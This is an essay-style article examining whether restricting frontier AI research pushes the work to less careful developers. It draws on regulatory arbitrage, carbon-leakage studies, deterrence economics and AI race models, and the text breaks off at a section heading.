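# Does restricting AI research favour developers who break the rules? Regulatory arbitrage, racing and regulatory capture

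## The argument that restriction favours rule-breakers

According to the displacement argument, restricting a risky activity shifts it to actors who take less care. Critics of strict oversight have used this argument against limits on nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). In its simplest form, the argument is that careful developers obey a strict rule while careless ones move abroad, hide their work or get the rule changed to suit them, so the dangerous research continues under less careful developers and the public ends up less safe than if the government had not intervened. The argument now mainly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Several proposals of 2026 would deliberately slow frontier AI.

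### Joy, Kurzweil and "relinquishment"

The AI version of the argument goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000 by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He argued that a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the newer technologies would require only knowledge and their products might copy themselves. Joy thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

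Joy considered enforcement. He cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention that followed. The Soviet Union signed that convention but secretly kept developing the weapons. Joy accepted that compliance is harder to check when forbidden work looks more like legitimate work, and that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, had large commercial markets. His proposal therefore required inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

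Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, shared Joy's fear but disagreed with his remedy. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that abandoning broad fields would "push these technologies underground where development would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation", leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. He added that nanotechnology was spread across countless separate projects, with no single programme to close, and that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for any company or country.

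Kurzweil did support narrower rules. He endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not develop devices able to replicate in the natural environment, and he also wanted regulators and police surveillance. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a later exchange in *Technology Review*, Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted the same safeguards, though the two men disagreed about nearly everything else. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how broad a prohibition could be before it drove work into secrecy.

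In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More took a harder line than Kurzweil, arguing that partial relinquishment raises the chance of disaster by "disarming the responsible". He thought less cautious developers would refuse even Kurzweil's narrow limits, so open societies should speed up and build defences. Taken this far, the argument counts against almost any restriction. But neither Kurzweil nor More named a field of research that had gone underground after a ban. More's nearest evidence was the spread of nuclear weapons, which shows that controls were incomplete but not that the controls made matters worse.

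### How writers on AI risk took it up

Fifteen years later the argument was established in the literature. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that would perform at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. They treated regulating research and relinquishing it as separate proposals, and discussed displacement under both.

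On relinquishment, the survey cites James Hughes, who held that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. Hughes, like Kurzweil, still favoured regulation through state agencies and international cooperation. On regulation, the survey cites James Miller, who expected treaties to fail because countries would cheat. Every nation might prefer that all hold back, he argued, but a secret AGI programme would be so easy to run that most would break their word. He saw the same pressure among companies, each reasoning that if it declines a risk, somebody else will take it first. The survey adds that limits in one country could give others a reason to hurry, and that developers who privately think a rule silly may follow only its letter.

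Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation, because international rules had worked for many technologies and an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They dismissed relinquishment as unworkable, since they knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had given up for good.

They repeated the view that AGI needs far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and would be easier to hide, while noting that cutting-edge research tends to need investments large enough for outsiders to notice. Frontier AI now takes so much compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run models) that the point about noticeable investments fits the leading developers better. The concern about hiding still applies to someone who quietly modifies an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it.

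By 2022 the objection was familiar enough to appear in lists of reasons for not slowing AI at all. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, reported a version from the blogger Scott Alexander in which a campaign for caution would mostly slow American work and discourage the most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first". Grace suspected that such reasoning came from a bad mental habit of treating any economic pressure as if it were unlimited, and any rule that fails to stop every dangerous project as if it stopped none.

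### The premises, and what would test them

Taken apart, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The rule binds careful developers more than careless ones.
2. The activity that careful developers give up continues elsewhere.
3. The activity is more dangerous there.
4. The harm reaches everyone, including the public that made the rule.
5. So the rule makes things worse.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for a voluntary pledge, because only the willing sign one. Testing it for a law means checking the record to see whether firms with poor safety histories leave or cheat while firms with good ones comply. The premise would fail for a standard that demands only what careful firms already do, because the burden would fall on careless firms. It would also fail for a rule that acts on a supplier everyone needs. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a suggestion by the writer Gwern Branwen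 to regulate chip factories, which are few, expensive and hard to build in secret.

The leakage rate measures how much of a restricted activity moves elsewhere. It is the increase in the activity outside a rule's reach divided by the decrease inside it. A new laboratory abroad is not sufficient evidence, because it might have opened anyway. If the activity fell sharply at home and rose little abroad, premise 2 would be false. This can happen because skilled people, investors and suppliers cluster in a few cities and do not quickly regroup elsewhere.

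People who make the argument tend to assume premise 3, that the activity is more dangerous elsewhere, without measuring it. It can be measured as relative hazard, which is the expected harm per unit of activity after the rule divided by the expected harm per unit before it. Accident records, staffing and inspection reports would be evidence. The premise may be false, because a company that relocates may keep its old procedures and the destination may have rules of its own.

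Whether the harm reaches everyone depends on the technology. An engineered pathogen can cross a border, but a road accident harms people only where it happens. When the harm is local, a rule can protect the public in its own jurisdiction while shifting the danger to people elsewhere. That is a moral objection to the rule, but it differs from the claim that the rule backfires.

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion depends on how much work stops, how much moves to less careful developers, and how much less careful they are. If nine-tenths of the work stops and a tenth moves to somewhat less careful developers, the world is safer.

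### Four ways to respond to a rule

Claims that restricted work goes "underground" or "abroad" group together choices that leave very different evidence. A developer facing a new rule can also drop the work or change it to comply. The rule is meant to produce this response, and the displacement argument is little help in estimating how often it happens.

Instead of breaking a rule, a developer can legally and openly avoid it through regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity, often by moving it, so that a stricter rule no longer applies. Governments sometimes respond with extraterritorial rules, which bind foreign firms because they sell into or affect the country that made the rules.

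Evasion, unlike arbitrage, means breaking a rule that does apply, usually in secret. Applying the rule more widely does not prevent evasion unless someone can find the offender. The remedy is verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or records that a party keeps to a rule or treaty. Kurzweil warned of evasion and Hughes of arbitrage, and evidence that one happens is not evidence that the other does.

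Finally, the developer can stay put and lobby to have the rule weakened, delayed or written to suit its own business, which may leave the rule controlling very little.

### Racing and capture

Racing is one of two pressures said to push developers away from compliance. It means cutting safety or compliance because a rival might otherwise get there first. It supports premise 2, since a developer who sees a competitor held back has more to gain by pressing on, and premise 3, since whoever presses on does so in a hurry. It is less clear how racing bears on premise 1, because a race can make careful developers careless even without any rules. Racing can also be a reason to regulate, since a rule that covers all the main rivals relieves each of them of the need to rush. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, questioned the comparison with an arms race, because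 one side can win a conventional race, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI. A developer who believed that would have much less reason to race.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement are steered towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. Sotala and Yampolskiy touch on it briefly, noting that established interest groups would have money at stake in either hastening AGI or delaying it. Capture supports premise 1, because a captured rule is lightest on the firms that helped to shape it, however careless they are. But it weakens premise 2, because a firm with an accommodating regulator has no reason to leave. A captured rule can therefore fail without displacing any research, and the remedy would be a more independent regulator rather than no rule. Regulators also do not always favour industry. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so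 far from our technological temptations project*, pointed out that they take the blame when something they approved goes badly and get little credit when it goes well, which gives them a strong reason to refuse approval.

### Technologies that people have held back

The standard reply to the displacement argument is that some valuable technologies have gone unused, or nearly so, for decades without careless rivals rushing in. The fullest collection of such cases comes from AI Impacts, a research group to which Grace and Korzekwa both belong. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that actor. The group has investigated three, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, gives rough figures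 for what each restraint has cost.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Key dates | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | First proposed in 1974; scientific taboo broken in 2006 | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | American plant cancelled in 1964; Italian referendum in 1987; German shutdown decision in 2011 | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
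| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | From 1974, when American law created ethics review boards | Review boards with more to fear from approving than from refusing |

Geoengineering is the hardest of these cases for the displacement argument to explain. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere at $1–10 billion a year, against benefits to a large country of at least tens of billions. No government has done it, although one could pay for it alone. The restraint came largely from a fragile norm among climate scientists. According to Korzekwa, after one prominent researcher broke that norm in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

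In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counted 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states had undertaken or considered, most of which they abandoned. Grace pointed to human cloning, which hardly any country pursues even though no explicit international agreement forbids it.

Some of the doubts about how much these examples prove come from the people who collected them. Korzekwa's main doubt is that those who held back may have stood to gain only part of the total benefit. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the general public as better health, and a vaccine maker might have earned little extra from finishing a month or two sooner. The gain that anyone actually gave up could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

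Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a more hostile criticism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity, and that cloning would take decades or longer to yield any competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint shows little. They thought the proper test was a technology with no substitute and a quick payoff, and that restraint had a poor record in such cases. Nuclear weapons spread, smugglers carried British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay closes with a recruitment notice. But the point about substitutes does not depend on their motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who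 favour regulation, had already made it about the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs, both of which had reasonable alternatives, whereas AGI probably has none. Nuclear weapons are a weaker example, because states gave up many weapons programmes. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejected the essay's determinism and argued that societies can still choose which technologies to advance first.

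Motives are also hard to recover. Maas warned in the Verfassungsblog essay that when a government drops a weapon for fear of its risks, it can later look as if the government had judged that the weapon would never work. Unbuilt technologies also leave few records, so any list of them is probably too short. He was still cautious about the prospects for restraining AI, which lacks several things that helped restraint in the past, including strong public aversion and a long development period with nothing to sell. Korzekwa added the practical difficulty that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is obvious.

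For all their determinism, Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that they can forgo it for good. The displacement argument is about the period of delay: who carries on in the meantime, and how carefully. A list of abandoned technologies does not settle that, and neither does a list of smuggled ones. It takes particular rules, examined one at a time with the same four questions:

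1. How much of the activity moved? The answer tests premise 2, and it has to separate relocation from growth that was coming anyway.
2. Did the activity become more dangerous? This tests premise 3, and a laxer address is not enough to establish it.
3. Could anyone detect it? Legal relocation usually shows up in public records. Where the response was to hide, a lack of known violations may mean only that nobody was able to look.
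4. What did the rule achieve anyway? A rule that leaks may still have reduced the total, bought time or protected the people living nearest to the risk.

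## When a rule moves activity and when it only reduces it

Moving to escape a rule costs money, so a firm moves only if staying would cost more. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer built an influential account of regulatory arbitrage on this comparison. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) sets out his definition, in which parties exploit a gap between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. Fleischer's example is a company that could keep its managers in check most cheaply as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Its business stays the same, and it accepts the extra cost of keeping managers in check because the tax saving is larger.

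Fleischer describes the people who use regulatory arbitrage to avoid rules as rich, sophisticated, well advised and politically connected (abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). That complicates the premise that restriction favours the careless, because arbitrage takes lawyers and money, which a careful firm may have and a careless one may lack.

Pollman distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which uses differences between legal labels. The founders of the music-sharing service Kazaa set it up in the Netherlands and, after a lawsuit there, sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. The ride-hailing company Uber instead classed its drivers as contractors so that employment law would not apply to them. Its cars stayed on the same streets, so a leakage rate would be zero even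 though the law had lost much of its force.

### Firms that plan to change the law

Uber also shows how a company can try to change a rule instead of moving or complying. Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, studied companies whose business plan includes changing a law that stands in their way. Such a company opens first, often on a doubtful reading of the law, and tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react. Then it recruits its customers to lobby for it. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to cap Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. But Pollman reports that in 2018 the city council limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about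 23 per cent.

A company chooses this route over arbitrage when it has nowhere suitable to move. Taxi laws differed from city to city but blocked Uber's business in most of them, and Uber wanted to operate worldwide, so moving to one city that allowed its business would have gained it little. The strategy also needs many users who are easy to reach and willing to complain, so the maker of a popular chatbot could try it but a laboratory with no public product could not. It works better against city and state laws than national ones, which take more money and time to change.

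Barry and Pollman saw some good in the practice because it can undo laws that protect taxi owners or car dealers at the public's expense, but they warned that these companies pursue profit and will not reliably push for what is best for society. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favourable, and describes such lawbreaking as an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. That defence is stronger for taxis than for dangerous research, because city officials can watch an illegal taxi service for a year and learn whether people like it, but a year without an accident shows very little about a rule meant to prevent a rare disaster.

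### What makes an activity easy to move

| Feature | Easier to move | Harder to move |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets | Software, or a company's legal address | A factory, or warehouses that must stand near customers |
| Staff | A few specialists willing to relocate | A workforce drawn from a local pool of talent |
| Delivery | Files and online services | Bulky goods that pass through a port |
| Customers | People a firm can serve from abroad, such as online gamblers | People it must serve in person, such as taxi passengers |

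Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, attribute most of these differences to what a government can physically seize. Police can close a factory and customs officers can stop a shipment of cars, though they often miss drugs, which are small, valuable and easy to disguise. Digital services involve no physical goods to seize, and online casinos have long served customers in countries that ban them. Governments find it hard to block the casinos' websites without side effects.

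A firm can also move only the step that a rule forbids. Google scanned books for its Google Books service in the United States, where the courts accepted its defence of fair use, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe, where the scanning might have infringed copyright. AI developers can likewise train a model in one country and sell it in another. However, training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to move once built, so a new rule is more likely to affect where a developer builds next than to make it move its existing data centres.

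Research has moved for regulatory reasons. Amazon announced a drone-delivery service in 2013, when the American aviation regulator had restrictive rules and long waits for test permits. The company took its drone research to Britain and to a site across the Canadian border. Congress did not order a more permissive approach until 2018. Pollman treats the move as a loss of innovation for the United States but gives no evidence on whether the tests became more dangerous.

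Pollman is more interested in why such moves are not more common, given how much laws differ around the world. Fleischer listed five restraints: anti-avoidance laws, the cost of restructuring a deal, lawyers' professional reputations, their ethics, and the political risk of offending officials. He thought reputation and ethics had almost no effect in practice. Pollman adds public approval, which Uber lost in London. The city's transport authority refused to renew its licence in 2017, partly because the company had built software to hide its cars from enforcement officers in other places. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal in 2018, after accepting independent oversight and agreeing to report alleged crimes.

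Pollman's other restraint is that a firm cannot choose a place for one rule alone, because it must also accept the place's other laws and its supply of skilled workers and investors. Facebook had used an Irish office for low taxes, but the office brought 1.5 billion users under the European Union's new privacy law, and Facebook changed its terms to put those users under its American headquarters. When Amazon invited cities to bid for a second headquarters, many offered lucrative deals, but it chose the Washington and New York areas, two of the most expensive in the country. It soon dropped the New York site after a public outcry. These are individual stories about very large companies and cannot show how often this restraint keeps firms from moving, but they give good reason to doubt that a lighter rule elsewhere is enough to make a firm leave.

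### When a leaky rule backfires

Let the amount of activity before a rule be 1, and the harm it does also be 1. After the rule, a share *s* stays and has relative hazard *r*. A share *m* moves out of the rule's reach and has relative hazard *k*. The rest stops and does no harm. Total harm is then

*sr* + *mk*

and the rule backfires if this exceeds 1. Rearranged, the condition is that *k* must be greater than (1 − *sr*) / *m*.

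Suppose 80 per cent of the activity stays and becomes half as hazardous, 15 per cent moves, and 5 per cent stops. The part that stays causes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original harm. Total harm then depends on how hazardous the part that moves becomes.

| Relative hazard of displaced activity (*k*) | Harm at home | Harm elsewhere | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | The rule reduces harm by 15% |
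| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Break-even |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.15 | The rule backfires |

In this example, activity falls by 0.20 at home and rises by 0.15 elsewhere, a leakage rate of 75 per cent. Despite this leakage, the rule still reduces harm unless the displaced work becomes more than four times as dangerous, because most of the benefit comes from the firms that stayed and became safer.

Without that improvement, the rule has much less margin. If the firms that stay are as hazardous as before, *r* is 1, harm at home is 0.8, and break-even falls to *k* = 1.33. The test is then only whether the leakage rate multiplied by *k* exceeds 1. The displacement argument therefore applies much more strongly to a rule that only drives work out, such as a ban on some projects, than to a safety standard that improves the work that remains.

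A rule can also backfire even if no developer moves, if it makes *r* greater than 1. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it to a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no standard. The remedy in that model is a stronger or better-placed rule, while people who make the displacement argument usually recommend the opposite.

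### Where the sum misleads

Estimates of *r* and *k* can be wrong if the firms that leave differ from those that stay. If the leavers had always been four times as hazardous as the average and the stayers half as hazardous, comparing each group with the old average would give *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 4. An observer would conclude that the rule had made the stayers safer and the leavers more hazardous, even though no firm had changed its conduct. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to follow the same firms before and after the rule.

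A more serious difficulty arises when one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth developer has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 54 per cent. A rule that stopped the nine careful developers would remove nine-tenths of the activity but lower that chance only to 50 per cent. The amount of activity is almost irrelevant here, and a rule is useful to the extent that it restrains the tenth developer.

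Timing can also matter more than volume. Suppose a careful developer would finish a dangerous system in 2030 and a careless one in 2031, and a rule delays only the careful one by two years. No work has moved, so *m* is zero and the sum shows no backfire. But the careless developer now finishes first, and if the first such system determines what happens afterwards, the rule has made things worse. A rule that delayed both by two years would keep their order and allow two more years of safety research, even if the total amount of work eventually returned to its old level. An assessment of a rule on frontier AI should therefore consider, besides *sr* + *mk*, who is closest behind the developers the rule slows and whether it slows them too.

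### When breaking the rule pays

A firm considering arbitrage has to weigh only the cost of moving, but a firm considering evasion must also weigh the chance of being caught. The usual way of analysing the choice to evade comes from an essay by the economist Gary Becker, first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from the best lawful use of their time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as violent crime.

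A firm that cares only about expected money complies when the saving from evasion is less than the chance of detection times the penalty. If evasion saves $50 million and the penalty is $400 million, a 10 per cent chance of detection makes the expected penalty only $40 million, so the firm evades. It complies once the chance of detection exceeds 12.5 per cent, or about 11 per cent if a court also takes back the $50 million from firms it catches. Racing makes compliance less likely because it adds the value of beating a rival to what the firm saves by evading.

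By this calculation, a government could get the same result by leaving detection at 10 per cent and raising the penalty to $600 million, which would cost it less than hiring more inspectors. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society's losses are lowest when detection is very rare and punishment very heavy. But he also had evidence from studies of seven serious crimes across American states, which generally found that the number of offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks. Those crimes were offences such as robbery and car theft, and companies may respond differently.

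Huge fines are a limited deterrent for companies because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $100 million faces an effective penalty of at most $100 million, whatever the statute provides, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter it from breaking a rule to save $50 million. This is a reason to spend money on verification and to punish people as well as firms. Barry and Pollman observed that a company can treat a low fine as a running cost, and that Uber for a time paid its drivers' fines in Paris. Where American states made unlicensed money transfer a crime punishable by prison, mobile-payment companies were noticeably less willing to test the limits of the law. If a regulator makes it known that it will not enforce a rule, the expected penalty is zero, however severe the statutory penalty.

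### What studies of carbon leakage have found

Economists have put the most effort into estimating leakage in climate policy. Many governments run emissions trading systems, which cap total emissions and make companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Factories outside the system pay nothing, so production and investment may shift towards them. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies, selected from more than a thousand articles found in two large research databases. Some studies used economic models to predict leakage, while others looked for it afterwards in trade, investment and emissions records.

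In 25 of the modelling studies, predicted leakage ranged from −8.25 per cent to 90 per cent. A negative figure means that emissions also fell outside the system, for instance because cleaner technology spread. The mean was 27 per cent, while earlier surveys of such models reported averages nearer 15 per cent.

The backfire test applies directly to these figures because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. A leakage rate in tonnes already includes any difference in how dirty the displaced production is. The rule backfires only if the rate exceeds 100 per cent, and even the highest estimate was below that. In the most heavily studied case of displacement, the models predict that the rules lose part of their effect, sometimes most of it, but still reduce total emissions.

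Chen and colleagues also compared 217 estimates to see what made leakage higher or lower. Each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions inside the system lowered predicted leakage by nearly 5 points. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues that the review cites, the part of leakage that comes from lost competitiveness falls from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joins the European Union's effort. Measures against leakage, such as a carbon charge on imports, lowered the rate by about 9 points, while a higher carbon price made almost no difference. The type of model made a larger difference than those measures did. Models of the whole economy gave results about 17 points lower than other models, so part of the range comes from the economists' methods rather than the policies.

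The studies done after policies took effect had less consistent results. They found leakage in particular places, such as electricity that American states with a carbon price imported from states without one, and investment that left the European and Chinese systems. Results were mixed on trade in goods and on whether companies shifted emissions among their own plants. The investment findings are the closest in this review to the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that dirty industries migrate to countries with weak environmental rules. They support the part about where firms invest, but they do not establish how much dirtier the new plants were. For a poison such as lead, that would matter as much as how many plants moved.

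Carbon leakage rates remain hard to estimate from actual events. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, described the leakage rate as subject to significant uncertainty. They instead estimated a separate rate for each country from recorded changes in the energy prices its industries paid, which vary much more than the handful of emissions trading systems do.

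The 27 per cent estimate for carbon leakage should not be applied directly to AI research. Software teams can move more easily than cement and steel plants, which suggests that AI research would leak more. But few groups anywhere can replace a leading AI laboratory, whereas a foreign steel mill can easily fill the gap when a domestic one cuts production, because one tonne of steel is much like another. Carbon leakage also includes effects that involve no relocation, because when a large region burns less coal, the world price falls and others burn more. As an illustration, if 27 per cent of restricted research did reappear elsewhere, and the research that stayed became no safer, the displaced research would have to be about 3.7 times as dangerous as before for the rule to backfire.

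### Large markets that export their rules

A large market with strict rules can pull companies towards those rules instead of towards the country with the lightest ones. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. Car manufacturers met California's strict exhaust limits because they did not want to lose buyers there, and other states later adopted the same limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European Union's version the Brussels effect.

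For a rule to spread beyond its own market, it must apply to what a firm sells there, wherever the firm makes it. The firm then can't escape the rule by moving its factory, only by giving up those customers. Lancieri and colleagues summarise the conditions. The market must be large, its regulators capable and its rules strict. What they regulate must be unable to move easily to another jurisdiction, and the product must be cheaper to make in one version than in several. Apple met the European Union's requirement for USB-C charging sockets by fitting them to iPhones worldwide from the iPhone 15 on, although it could have kept its old socket elsewhere. No other government had enough interest in the old socket to object.

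Where this happens, *k* can fall below 1, because activity outside the rule's territory also becomes safer. The standard also improves work that was never inside the territory, a gain that *sr* + *mk* omits. But a company that can cheaply make a separate version, or delay a launch in one region, has less reason to adopt the strict standard everywhere, and AI services are easier to divide by region than telephones are. Apple and Meta have both held AI models back from Europe. The effect also reaches only those who want to sell, because a government weapons programme or a secret group with no customers has no market access to lose.

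### A game between governments and AI firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold combine these forces in a game with three moves. They use "evasion" to mean moving an activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. This is often legal, and "arbitrage" is a better word for it.

The government first decides whether a new technology is harmful enough to regulate. If it is, the government normally begins with a rule that applies only within its borders. Local rules deal adequately with most conduct and are cheaper to enforce, because the state has its own police, staff and information there. Companies then compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving, and some may leave the market. The government then decides whether to tolerate the firms that have moved or pursue them through stricter enforcement or an extraterritorial rule.

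American law provides an example of all three moves. A federal appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they store it. Competition law had changed in the same way earlier, when American and European authorities began to prosecute foreign firms for price-fixing agreements made abroad that raised prices in the authorities' own markets. Firms can anticipate this response, which is one reason Lancieri and colleagues think companies seldom move when a new rule arrives.

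Play can go round several times before it settles into one of four local outcomes.

| Local outcome | How it comes about | What follows for the displacement argument |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | The government sees little harm, or expects enforcement to cost too much | Nothing moves and nothing becomes safer |
| Compliance | Moving costs too much, or firms expect the government to follow them | The rule works as intended |
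| A mixture | Some firms comply while others escape, and the government cannot stop them all | The result depends on how many escape and how dangerous they are |
| Withdrawal | Complying is too costly and escape looks hopeless | Local users lose the product, but the firm may carry on elsewhere |

Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, an example of withdrawal that Lancieri and colleagues give in their summary for the website ProMarket. Both companies kept building their products, so a withdrawal protects a country only from harms that cannot cross its border.

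In the global version of the game, other governments can respond. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the gain with its new host country through jobs, salaries and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues describe Ireland's treatment of technology companies in these terms, and say that Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. This strengthens the displacement argument considerably, because firms can help to create a lax destination where none existed before the rule.

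Governments can respond by applying their rules abroad, signing a treaty, or closing their markets and favouring local firms. Which of these happens depends on how much countries disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Countries tolerate some arbitrage, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection law |
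| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and countries can bridge their differences | Cooperation on reviewing international mergers |
| One country's rule spreads (the Brussels effect) | Governments do not agree on a common rule, but firms prefer one product and nobody forbids the strict version | USB-C sockets |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

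Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation among allies. They think governments now regard AI as too important to national security to accept foreign rules, whether by treaty or through the market. They cite a January 2025 American executive order, which rescinded several safety and transparency requirements, as a bid to attract developers from stricter countries. In their view, a general agreement would require something like a shared belief that AI threatens humanity, and they saw no sign of such a belief.

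Their forecast rests partly on a technical judgement that the shortage of AI chips will ease and that good training data will become the scarcer input. Data crosses borders far more easily than chips do, so this shift would make it easier to move activity away from a rule. If chips remain scarce, governments can still count, tax or seize them as physical objects, and anyone working at the frontier will still find it difficult to move.

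The game has no numbers, and almost any sequence of events would fit one of its eight outcomes, so it is better as a guide to what each side might do next than as a prediction. It also leaves out how careful firms are, so reckless and scrupulous developers alike choose between complying, moving and leaving on cost alone. The game can therefore help explain why *m* is large or small, but *k* has to come from the records of firms that moved.

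## How racing and captured regulators weaken compliance

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race.

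The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

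Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that capabilities range evenly from 0 to *μ*. All the teams choose the same safety level, *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to that team, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and would now win with a more dangerous system, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

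*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this figure exceeds 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so expects to pay less for its own recklessness. Enmity adds to the danger by making defeat worse. A wide range of capability reduces it, because cutting corners then seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

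| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts safety if its lead over the second is small. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and capability ranges up to 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first when there are more teams.

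These results depend on strong assumptions. The highest score always wins, the winner takes everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing whether its rivals have been careful. The model also has no regulator, so it shows why developers might neglect safety when no rule exists, but not whether they would obey one. Winner-takes-all races still dominate this kind of modelling, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

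### What later models change

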